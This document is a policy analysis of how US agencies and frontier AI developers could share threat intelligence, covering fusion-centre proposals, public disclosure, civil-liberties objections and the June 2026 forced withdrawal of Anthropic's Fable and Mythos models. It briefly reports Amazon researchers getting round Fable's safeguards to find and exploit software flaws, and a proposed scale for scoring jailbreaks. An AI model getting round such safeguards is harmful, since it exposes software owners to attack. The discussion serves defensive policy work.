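| Rosen and Covino | Director of National Intelligence, working with CAISI | A reserve of outside experts | Company reports combined with intelligence, then sent to agencies and industry | A legal mandate and $84 million a year for CAISI |
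| Hersman | Government and companies jointly; host agency undecided | A small core of US citizens | Classified intelligence to companies; signs of misuse and capability findings to agencies | Secure buildings and computers, shared staff, legal protection |

### An intelligence hub or a civilian one

Rosen and Covino divide the work between an intelligence office and a civilian one. CAISI, the civilian office, would be developers' main contact. It would gather reports from them and from outside evaluators, since it is better placed to see what the industry knows. The Director of National Intelligence's office would combine these reports with classified intelligence and pass the results to CISA and other agencies that defend networks. It would also send warnings to companies, at whatever level of secrecy the recipients could handle.

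Mitch and colleagues are less sure about CAISI. They want a single agency to deal with AI companies, partly because their interviewees found the number of government contacts confusing. They think CISA or the NSA may be better suited to work based on intelligence. The NSA already has the intelligence, but a company may be more comfortable reporting a break-in to CISA, which is not a spy agency.

Banerjee and Aarne also choose a civilian lead, the Department of Homeland Security, but would make the NSA, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence members of the ISAC. The intelligence agencies would then take part in the exchange without running it.

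Hersman wants the fusion centre to use the intelligence agencies' buildings, computers and legal powers, but to have no part in collecting foreign intelligence or enforcing the law. "Clear firewalls" would stop officials from using companies' information to punish them. Hersman models the centre on the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts from different agencies combine what they know about terrorist threats, but would add a governing body with company representatives, so that companies could object if they gave information and got little back.

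The government has since moved towards an intelligence lead, but without Hersman's safeguards. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, whose remit extends well beyond threat intelligence to contact with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). MeriTalk reported that Clayton has also said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". Developers may doubt that a firewall would hold if the official who receives their warnings is also designing the rules for holding them responsible.

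### A new body or an existing one

CSET argues that using existing bodies would be faster and cheaper than creating new ones. The Frontier Model Forum could give agencies one point of contact for several companies, and CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative could share more intelligence with developers. But agencies would need another way to reach xAI, which was not in the Forum's pilot.

Mitch and colleagues would first ask companies what they need and check whether an existing body can supply it. They support an ISAC for AI only if developers give a strong "demand signal", because companies hardly used some of the forums the government set up in the past. A cheaper alternative would be a special group for frontier developers inside the information technology industry's existing ISAC.

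Banerjee and Aarne think a developer ISAC is needed now. They read the one in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as serving only infrastructure sectors that use AI, not the companies that build it. The plan's wording is less clear. It calls for sharing "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", and Cybersecurity Dive expected AI companies to take part. Banerjee and Aarne would settle this by naming the members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with the large cloud providers whose data centres hold the models.

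Hersman argues that no existing body has the secure communications, legal powers and cleared staff for the most sensitive work. This is compatible with much of what the others propose, because they are mostly concerned with different information. A developer ISAC could handle a list of malicious internet addresses without a secure building, and a small classified centre could handle material that needs one, such as intelligence about a state's biological weapons programme. Hersman wanted agencies to include the centre in their response to Memorandum 11, but there has been no public sign of such a centre.

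### What would pass, and who could read it

Mitch and colleagues give an example of how the exchange could work in practice:

1. An intelligence agency learns of a phishing campaign against AI companies and writes a sanitised version of its report.
2. The lead agency sends this to the companies' security teams.
3. The teams search their own systems and report back, even if they find nothing.
4. The lead agency combines the replies, removes the companies' names and passes the findings to the intelligence agencies.
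5. Companies that found traces of the attack receive further details.

The last step would give companies feedback, which they are not yet promised through any US channel. The third step is also useful, because a report of finding nothing helps analysts see how far a campaign has spread.

Most of the people in this example could work without a clearance. Those with clearances can discuss more, but only in a secure room and with the few others who hold them. Hersman would therefore clear only a small group, give one-off briefings on the most sensitive subjects and share sanitised information with everyone else. Only US citizens can hold clearances, so Hersman considers it unrealistic to share secrets widely within companies that employ many foreigners.

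Companies would send the fusion centre suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, findings about what their models can do, and evidence that foreign actors are targeting them. They would withhold trade secrets and logs that identify users. Withholding these logs would protect privacy but could make attackers harder to identify, since Anthropic relied partly on such data to trace the distillation accounts. Hersman does not say exactly how to distinguish a suspicious pattern from an identifiable log, and the centre would need a rule for this before it opened.

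Banerjee and Aarne want agencies and developers to share more technical detail. Agencies would disclose unrepaired flaws in the software that developers use, warn them of ongoing operations, and say which state or group they think is responsible. Developers would report new kinds of attack on models, such as data poisoning, as well as ordinary break-ins.

### Law, money and staff

Export control may be the hardest legal problem. US law restricts who may receive information that could help someone build certain weapons, so a developer that finds its model can produce such information could face civil or criminal penalties for sending the finding to the wrong person. Hersman argues that this makes saying nothing safer. A formal centre could establish who may receive what, although Hersman expects that some restrictions would need a change in the law.

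Another worry is that competition authorities may suspect collusion when rivals pool information. Under Hersman's plan, companies would send anonymised data to the centre instead of to each other. Banerjee and Aarne want Homeland Security to declare that developers may share details of attacks on models. But the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce competition law, so a declaration from Homeland Security alone would give companies little protection. Mitch and colleagues suggest that Congress extend CISA 2015 to cover AI developers and flaws specific to AI.

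Rosen and Covino estimate that part of their plan, funding CAISI, would cost at least $84 million a year. That would pay for all of CAISI's work, including model tests, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of sharing information. Hersman would have companies and the government split the costs and lend each other staff. Protection from some lawsuits could also encourage companies to join.

Staff could be harder to find than money. Rosen and Covino propose a "National AI Reserve Corps" of experts, already vetted and cleared by the government, who could be called up as temporary employees in a crisis. Mitch and colleagues propose that government teams attack AI companies' systems to test their defences, as they already do free of charge for defence contractors. These teams can use classified intelligence to imitate a foreign state's methods. But they are short of people, and CISA's team,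 which spent about eight months testing a single federal agency in one exercise, lost staff in early 2025.

The government could also help companies check their employees for ties to foreign intelligence services. Full clearances would exclude the many foreign researchers in AI. A lighter background check could include them, but Mitch and colleagues say it would require new legal powers. The government has done something similar for chemical plants, where it used a terrorism watchlist to screen people seeking access and identified at least ten with suspected links to terrorism.

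### What the authors promise

Hersman expects the most from standing channels, which would help developers design safeguards around what hostile actors are trying to do, let agencies spot patterns of misuse that no single company can see, and allow both to respond to a crisis with procedures they had already practised. Rosen and Covino expect defenders to repair flaws before attackers can use them, if warnings arrive in time. Banerjee and Aarne expect each developer to learn from attacks on the others.

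CSET mainly argues that its measures offer practical benefits "with minimal downside risk", and that many of them are possible without new laws or funding. Mitch and colleagues think intelligence would help executives decide how much to spend on security and help their staff detect intrusions earlier. But they rate the security their voluntary option would achieve as "low", the worst of the four options they compared, because it would improve only certain areas and only at companies that chose to take part.

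## The case for telling the public as well

Standing channels reach only the organisations that take part in them, and most potential victims of an attack don't take part. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies expected the targets to include hospitals and water treatment plants, few of which employ anyone who could read a classified report.

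Some writers therefore want agencies and developers to tell the public much of what they tell each other. They could do this and still keep private channels. Kendrea Beers's CSET post, which proposes sharing intelligence through existing bodies, also argues that a lot of information about frontier AI should be public. The think tank CNAS (2025) also wants the federal government to be able to detect, analyse and communicate new AI risks.

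### The resilience argument

The main argument is that public understanding strengthens national resilience, a country's ability to withstand an attack or shock, keep essential services running and recover. It rests on four claims:

1. Most of those who must defend themselves will never hold a clearance.
2. People who understand a threat prepare for it, report it and are harder to deceive.
3. An informed public supports the cost of defence and can hold agencies and companies to account.
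4. Openness lowers mistrust abroad.

Many security professionals at infrastructure companies will never learn the results of the classified model tests under Order 14409, according to Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026). Sweden's figures give an idea of how many workplaces are involved. In January 2026 the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency began sending advice on crisis and war to 130,000 of them, according to its *New brochure to strengthen the role of businesses in total defence* (2026). No government could give someone at each of them a security clearance. Many small organisations can leave the technical work to a supplier, but they still need to know enough to ask the supplier about it.

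The claim about preparation depends more on the threat. The Swedish Government's *This is civil defence* explains that if more people can manage on their own for a while, agencies can concentrate on those in the most difficulty. That works for a power cut, because anyone can store water, but a hospital patient can do very little about a flaw in the hospital's software. Public information about AI threats probably helps most when it reaches people who can act on it, such as water company engineers who receive phishing emails and could report them.

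Events in December 2026 illustrate that people need a fair amount of detail to hold a government to account for more than its tone. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Within days, Britain's opposition leader, Kemi Badenoch, called the country's 2031 target for moving to stronger encryption "too long", and a cabinet minister had to defend the government's pace, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. But Badenoch and the public did not know exactly what the companies had found, so they could not tell whether 2031 was too late.

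Beers warns that too much secrecy could lead other countries to misread what the United States is doing. Hickok thinks that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them, and that secret decisions will push allies towards other suppliers. Their arguments are plausible for allies, but a rival might be more alarmed than reassured to read that an American model has become much better at hacking.

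### Total defence in Sweden and Finland

Sweden and Finland already treat informing citizens as part of defence planning. Sweden's total defence doctrine combines military and civil defence, and every citizen aged 16 to 70 has a duty to contribute. In November 2024 the government sent 5.2 million households a brochure, the fifth of its kind since the Second World War, according to the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency's *The brochure "In case of crisis or war"* (2024). It asks people to have enough water, food, heating and cash to manage for at least a week, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2025). It also warns about cyberattacks and disinformation. An earlier edition told readers to ask whether any claim was fact or opinion and "who has put this out?", according to The Local's *Sweden releases updated booklet of war precautions in English* (2018).

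The more relevant document for AI is *The Strategic Environment and Planning Assumptions for Swedish Total Defence, 2025–2030*, which the Swedish Armed Forces and Sweden's civil defence agency published in May 2026. It sets out seven scenarios, which could happen at the same time, and describes how a war might affect society. Sweden must be able to keep going through at least three months of a major European war, and civilian organisations must manage on their own resources for at least two weeks of that. The document is unclassified and meant especially for organisations that take no part in the military's operational planning. A food distributor, for example, can use it to decide how much stock to hold without seeing any secret plan.

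Finland calls its doctrine comprehensive security. According to the Security Committee's *Comprehensive security*, authorities, businesses, voluntary organisations and citizens jointly protect seven vital functions of society, including defence capability and "psychological resilience". The committee's *Security strategy for society Leaflet* (2025) describes individuals' knowledge, skills and attitudes as the foundation of resilience, and information sharing as one of the model's strengths.

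The doctrine does not guarantee confidence. In a 2026 survey, nearly four in ten Finns did not trust society's ability to overcome major challenges, according to Sitra's *New security threats expose gaps in Finland's preparedness*. The survey is weak evidence of the doctrine's effect, however, because confidence might be lower without it.

Neither country designed its system for AI. Advice to store water stays good for decades, but a finding about what models can do may be out of date within months, so developers and agencies would have to publish much more often than the Swedish government sends out brochures. Sweden's way of dividing the material is easier to apply to AI. Its planners publish the assumptions that everyone needs and keep the operational details to themselves.

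### What agencies and companies could publish

| Material | Example | What readers could do with it | What would stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessments | The September 2026 advisory on distillation | Decide which threats to plan for | How agencies got the intelligence |
| Anonymised cases | Phishing emails sent to an unnamed water company | Recognise and report similar emails | The victim's name and data that identifies users |
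| Capability findings | A test showing that a model can break into company networks | Judge how urgently to improve defences | Test questions and working attack methods |
| Protective advice | Guidance on replacing weak encryption | Fix or replace their own systems | Details of a flaw that others could exploit |

Agencies already publish threat assessments and protective advice. In June 2026, for example, the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint statement on how AI is changing cyber risk (NSA, 2026).

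Whether to publish capability findings is more disputed. In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, although it was expected to keep testing them and working with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, according to Senator Budd's office (2026). In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, criticised CAISI's "refusal to publish findings" on how Chinese AI manipulates content, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna raises alarm* (2026). Khanna also cited a preliminary evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by CAISI and its British counterpart, so some findings were still becoming public.

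Beers accepts that capability findings may need careful handling, but sees strong reasons to publish even relatively sensitive ones, because researchers, charities and others outside government could then respond to them. Beers also wants companies to publish how they want their models to behave, who has access to the most dangerous capabilities, and enough evidence about risks for outside experts to form their own opinions. If companies do not do this voluntarily, Congress may have to require it.

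Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would start disclosure earlier, before a company trains a model. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) considers what companies could disclose, including the training dates, computing power, kind of data, expected capabilities and who will test the model. Schools, job centres and police forces would then have some warning before a company announces the model. Outsiders could also check the disclosures against each other, and would have good reason to ask why a company planning its largest ever training run predicted only a modest improvement.

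Belfield is cautious about what should be fully public. Publishing training dates and computing power could reveal a company's costs and release plans to competitors, and Belfield weighs this against the public benefit without reaching a conclusion. A company could say publicly whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and give the details of how it protects its data centres and staff only to its government. Belfield thinks keeping the locations of the largest data centres secret may achieve less, since their power supplies are visible in satellite images.

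Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, focuses on what the government should disclose about its own reviews. The White House has said it will keep the framework for reviewing models under Order 14409 secret, according to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. De Mooy wants it to publish:

- the kinds of capability that lead to a review
- yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long that took and what it decided
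- prompt notice, with reasons, whenever it restricts a model.

The tests themselves could stay classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with published limits on encryption strength and computer performance but secret assessment methods. De Mooy also notes that when the government shut off Anthropic's models for 19 days, customers learned without warning that an official decision could cut off a critical supplier.

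### Panic

Critics worry that people will panic if officials tell them about a danger before there is a remedy. The encryption discoveries are a good test of this because the government kept them quiet at first. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics, and that this stayed secret for months. By late November rumours were spreading that AI had broken the encryption that protects the internet.

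Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes Elliot Glazer complaining that those who had kept Anthropic's separate work on lattice cryptography secret for weeks "caused unnecessary panic". Mowshowitz is more sympathetic to Anthropic and thinks people would have complained about a warning whenever it came. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, wished commentators had waited for Anthropic to publish and for a group of outside cryptographers to explain what the results meant. The group found that the attack fell far short of breaking current standards.

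Supporters of disclosure reply that officials can prevent panic by saying how serious a threat is and what to do about it. The US agencies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's prime minister told people to be concerned but not alarmed, and a spokeswoman advised the public to keep devices up to date, as Smout reported in *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. But the warnings left out details, which left room for speculation, and two days after the American announcement OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny a hoax about a mathematical proof.

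### Help to adversaries

Publishing a weakness can help attackers as well as defenders. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the encryption work and use it to advance its own. Hickok, who otherwise strongly criticizes the classified tests, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

The usual reply is to publish the danger and the protection but withhold the method. The NSA told operators of sensitive networks to remove several kinds of encryption, without saying that anyone had weakened them. Defenders could act on this while attackers learned little about the discovery. But withholding that information also makes it harder for a company with limited staff to know which systems to replace first.

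In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic also argued that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) quotes them as saying that slowing legitimate research "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". This argument mainly defends continuing the research. It supports publishing the methods only if adversaries are close to finding them anyway, and the two companies did not publish the methods.

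### Threat inflation

Those who issue warnings may gain from them. An agency can use a frightening assessment to ask for a bigger budget. The companies behind the August letter also asked governments to spend more on cyber security, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft urge govts to boost defenses against AI cyber attacks* (2026), and some of those companies sell it. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that both companies stand to benefit if those models face more scrutiny.

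One reply, quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government*, is that the labs have good reasons to raise alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities", so the government needs to be able to test their models itself. Government testing deals with exaggeration by companies but does less about exaggeration by agencies, since the public would then have to trust the agencies' tests.

Publishing the evidence is a better safeguard. When Anthropic released its papers on lattice cryptography, outside experts could judge how serious the results were, but they could not judge the discoveries behind the NSA's warning. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the new finding "valid" without describing it. His statement offers some reassurance, but the Centre is also part of an intelligence agency.

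### Temporary ambiguity

Beers concedes that the government may want to be vague about new capabilities while policymakers work out a response. On this view, the months of silence about encryption were reasonable because officials and companies needed time to prepare advice. VandeHei praised the result as "smart, proactive thinking".

The delay may still have done harm. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. If so, some of what organisations sent with vulnerable encryption between the summer and December could eventually become readable. Trump had set deadlines for government systems in June, and organisations already had general advice to change their encryption, but they did not know of this new reason to hurry.

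Beers does not say how long ambiguity should last. De Mooy would keep specific technical findings classified, but never the existence, length or outcome of a review. The release of a fix is a natural end point for secrecy about a software flaw. An end point is harder to find for a capability such as skill at breaking encryption, because no single repair removes it and officials could always argue that they need more time.

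## The case for keeping the exchange narrow

Critics who would keep the exchange narrow distrust officials' discretion over how long to keep secrets and what to do with the information companies give them. They would let companies report attacks and agencies issue warnings, much as both do now, but would not build permanent channels for classified intelligence, user data or findings about models. No single organisation makes the whole argument, but civil liberties groups, a Republican senator and an industry body each make part of it.

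### Surveillance and pressure on speech

People tell chatbots about their health, marriages, work and politics, so a transcript can reveal a great deal about an innocent user. A malicious internet address reveals little about anyone but the attacker. A developer investigating misuse may have both kinds of information in the same file.

Civil liberties groups raised a version of this problem over CISA 2015, the law that protects companies when they share threat indicators. In March 2015 the ACLU (2015) and 25 other organisations objected that a draft would send personal information to the NSA in real time, whichever agency the company had given it to. Companies would have to remove a person's details only if they knew the person had no direct connection to the threat, so it would be easier to leave them in. Police could use the material to investigate crimes unrelated to hacking, including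 any that involved physical force. The groups argued that this would let police search private messages without the warrant they would otherwise need.

The ACLU letter also questioned whether wide sharing would work. It cited NSA director Mike Rogers, who had told Congress that personal data would slow the exchange and that the agency did not want it.

The final text did not satisfy critics of the draft either. In December 2015 a coalition that included the American Library Association and the conservative group FreedomWorks asked Congress to reject it, according to Fight for the Future's *19 civil liberties organizations oppose final version of dangerous cyber bill* (2015). The coalition warned that the president could now replace the Department of Homeland Security, a civilian body, as the lead agency for sharing.

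AI companies' safety systems could make the problem worse. Anthropic's Fable 5 model has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. The company also keeps customers' data for 30 days, partly to study attempts to get past the safeguards. Anthropic has not announced a plan to send blocked requests to the government. But if a standing channel passed them on automatically, agencies would receive the conversations of many ordinary programmers and security staff.

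Voluntary sharing can also avoid limits that apply when the government demands data. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they compelled Google to hand over phone location data (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The amendment restricts the government, so it generally protects users much less when a company hands over their data by choice.

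Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, is more concerned about speech. He objects to how CISA, the cyber defence agency, tried under President Biden to influence social media companies' decisions about posts on COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Agency officials denied at the time that they were censoring anyone, according to CyberScoop. Paul now refuses to support a long-term renewal of the information-sharing law, CISA 2015, without an amendment against government pressure on speech. The amendment would make it illegal, for example, to threaten a company by "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters", he said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

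An earlier draft by Paul would also have removed legal protection from companies whose security incidents broke their own privacy policies, according to Axios' *Rand Paul's last-minute demands push key cybersecurity law to the brink* (2025). Industry representatives thought this would undermine the whole programme. Senate aides complained that Paul was confusing the law with the agency that shares its initials. Five Senate and industry sources told CyberScoop that Paul cancelled a committee vote because fellow Republicans planned to strip out the changes.

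The aides have a point, because CISA 2015 covers threat indicators, not social media posts. But officials who are in frequent private contact with a company can raise other subjects, and an AI developer decides how its model answers questions about elections and vaccines. Congress could deal with this separately. In September 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee passed the JAWBONE Act, which would let people sue federal agencies and officials who coerce companies into suppressing lawful speech. The bill covers providers of AI systems, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning*.

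Paul may not be able to block renewal for much longer. Democrats won a 56–44 Senate majority in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so he should lose the chair in January.

### Favoured companies and dependent agencies

A developer that receives secret warnings can protect itself better than a competitor that does not, and can tell customers it is safer. Officials therefore influence competition when they choose whom to warn, even if they do not mean to.

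Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, so in April 2026 Anthropic gave it first to 12 technology and financial companies and then to about 40 more, which it chose in consultation with US security agencies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that these companies could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. It was reasonable to start with companies whose software runs important infrastructure, but foreign governments and businesses that wanted the same protection had to wait. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

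Companies that depend on officials for access also have a reason not to criticise them, which could affect what the public learns. Anthropic has promised to give the government its threat intelligence reports before it publishes them. Agencies could use the extra time to warn victims, but they could also ask for changes, and a company that needed their goodwill might find it hard to refuse. If an executive sees evidence in a classified briefing and disagrees with the government's conclusion, they cannot discuss that evidence in public.

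Agencies can also become dependent on AI companies. Memorandum 11, the June 2026 directive on AI in national security, criticizes earlier administrations for fostering "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The White House was referring to buying AI systems, but agencies could also come to depend on a vendor for information. An agency that cannot inspect a developer's records has to trust the developer's account of who misused its model.

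Officials also have to consider the motives of companies that report on each other. The warning that led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also develops its own AI. There is no evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith, and it told Anthropic about the problem promptly. Still, officials with several independent sources could better judge such a warning than officials who hear mostly from a few large companies.

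Fairness is a better argument against secretly choosing which companies receive information than against sharing it at all. If agencies warned every developer at once, or published the warning, no company would gain an advantage. Only the most sensitive information would still have to go to a few selected companies.

### Using the bodies that exist

The IT-ISAC, through which information technology companies exchange threat information, thinks the Trump administration's proposed AI-ISAC is unnecessary. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use. Companies have not set up separate centres for phishing or custom malware, because defenders need to see how attackers combine their methods. The IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats and exchanges information with the centres that serve other sectors. If the government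 has intelligence on AI threats, "there is nothing that prevents them from sharing this today".

The IT-ISAC has an interest in this, since a new centre might compete with it for members and attention. But its argument fits what has happened to CISA. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the past year, and blamed cuts to its staff and budget. A new centre would not help much if the agencies had too few people to write the warnings it would distribute. Developers also have to assign staff to each channel they join, and the United States already has several.

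The argument works less well for information about the models themselves. An existing ISAC can send a bank's security team a useful alert about AI-written phishing. But the team has little use for the details of a weakness in a frontier model's safeguards, and the developer would not want hundreds of companies to have them. Daniel thinks that existing legal definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would still update them for distillation attacks. The IT-ISAC's case is therefore mainly against a new organisation, and is compatible with the developers' group that Mitch and colleagues suggested setting up inside the IT-ISAC.

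### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Supporters and critics of closer relations could both cite the events of June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations for defensive work. Three days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw both.

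Trust was already low. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier version of Mythos, but Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. According to Herrera and Nolan, who cite the Washington Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked it to. SK Telecom, which some reports identified as the company, denied any link with China.

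Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify flaws in software. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

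The administration and Anthropic disagree even about when their discussions began. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and mentioned only a "national security threat". That evening the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter banning it from giving foreign nationals access without government approval. Under US export rules, the ban covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

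Officials thought Anthropic was not taking the danger seriously. One complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had known Fable's safeguards could fail and released the model anyway. Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to honour Executive Order 14409, but the order's framework for early access was not due until August, so the company had no finished procedure to follow. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

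Anthropic also argued that the weakness was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws as simple and says other public models could find them without anyone bypassing their safeguards. The company later reported that, in tests, several less capable models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who thought the government's response was out of proportion. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had billions of dollars at stake, but outsiders with access to the models could repeat the comparison.

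The government had Amazon's report, its own suspicions about the telecommunications company and experience of testing Fable before release, but no agreed way to judge how serious a weakness was. Anthropic had the model and could compare it with others, but the letter did not explain the government's specific concern. If officials had intelligence that a hostile state was about to exploit the weakness, Anthropic could not have known, and its tests would not have addressed that concern. Otherwise, Anthropic's comparison was probably the most important evidence available. Customers could not tell which was the case.

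The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had built a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers already thought so on 12 June, the officials who ordered the withdrawal either had not asked them or gave more weight to something else.

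The settlement widened the exchange of information. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to tell the government of "any malicious activity", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic described a narrower commitment to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns. The difference matters to users because "any malicious activity" could cover a teenager's attempt to break into a school computer. Civil liberties groups have long worried about terms this broad, and Anthropic accepted them while the government was keeping the company's main products off the market.

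The legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers lawmakers never designed for AI models used over the internet. A legal technology company sued, and members of Congress from both parties demanded an explanation. Lau and colleagues note that the Commerce Department has kept open the possibility of imposing controls again.

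### The Pentagon dispute and Memorandum 11

Anthropic had already been in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance within the United States and the control of autonomous weapons. When they failed to agree, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", making it the first US business to be given that label. The label barred military contractors from using the models in their work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

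A White House official told Axios that this dispute had nothing to do with the June withdrawal. Even if that is true, other developers could conclude that refusing the government one thing will make later dealings with it harder. The dispute also matters for civil liberties, because one of the uses Anthropic refused was surveillance.

Section 3(b) of Memorandum 11, which the White House issued a week before the withdrawal, turned a similar approach into a general policy. The memorandum orders contract terminations for repeated breaches of its policies, and these also cover subcontractors. A developer that wanted to enforce its own ban on certain uses could run into trouble, because it may not keep the power to switch off a system the military depends on. The same policies bar national security agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor speech. But the memorandum creates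 no rights enforceable in court, so a user or company that suspected a breach could not sue under it.

A company does not need a contract to send CISA a warning, so the one-year exception for threat intelligence sharing matters most for closer arrangements, such as paid analysis or work on classified systems. These also take the longest to build. If an agency has to justify the relationship every year under "enhanced oversight", neither side has much reason to invest in it. The company may also be careful about what it publishes as renewal approaches.

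### Settled channels as a reply

Supporters of standing channels draw the opposite lesson from June. Hersman, who wants a permanent centre for exchanging classified intelligence, agrees that trust is low after the government's "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" behaviour, but thinks this calls for more contact. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on what they happen to hear about and miss what companies hide. A developer that found dangerous biological capabilities in its next model might hesitate to report them after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The government would then lose time it needed to prepare vaccines and equipment.

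Leicht and Phillips-Robins would start with voluntary reviews by CAISI rather than put intelligence agencies in charge. They think these agencies prefer secrecy and central control, and have little experience of regulating companies at home. CAISI has more AI expertise than most of the government and a better chance of keeping developers' cooperation. Having a civilian office do the reviews also answers some of the civil liberties objections, although that office can still pass what it learns to the NSA.

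The events of June do not fully support the argument for more channels, because Anthropic already had plenty. It had worked with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies for ten weeks, and the US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release. The decisive information still came through a phone call between a chief executive and a cabinet secretary. The two sides lacked an agreed rule for what officials would do with bad news.

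Anthropic is drafting part of such a rule with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal would score a jailbreak on four questions: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question. Officials who disagreed would have to say which score they disputed. The scale does not cover secret intelligence about who is trying to use a jailbreak, so officials would need a way to include it. The scale would also be more credible if people outside the companies had helped to write it.

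### Safeguards that both sides might accept

| Safeguard | What critics have asked for | What supporters, companies or officials have offered | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Removal of personal data; police use only for hacking and imminent serious harm | A bill amendment that limits how companies use shared information | Similar limits on agencies |
| Separation from enforcement | A civilian lead agency; a right to sue over coercion | Hersman's firewalls; reviews by CAISI | A firewall written into law |
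| Equal access | No government choice of customers | The same rules for all frontier developers | Public criteria for early warnings and access |
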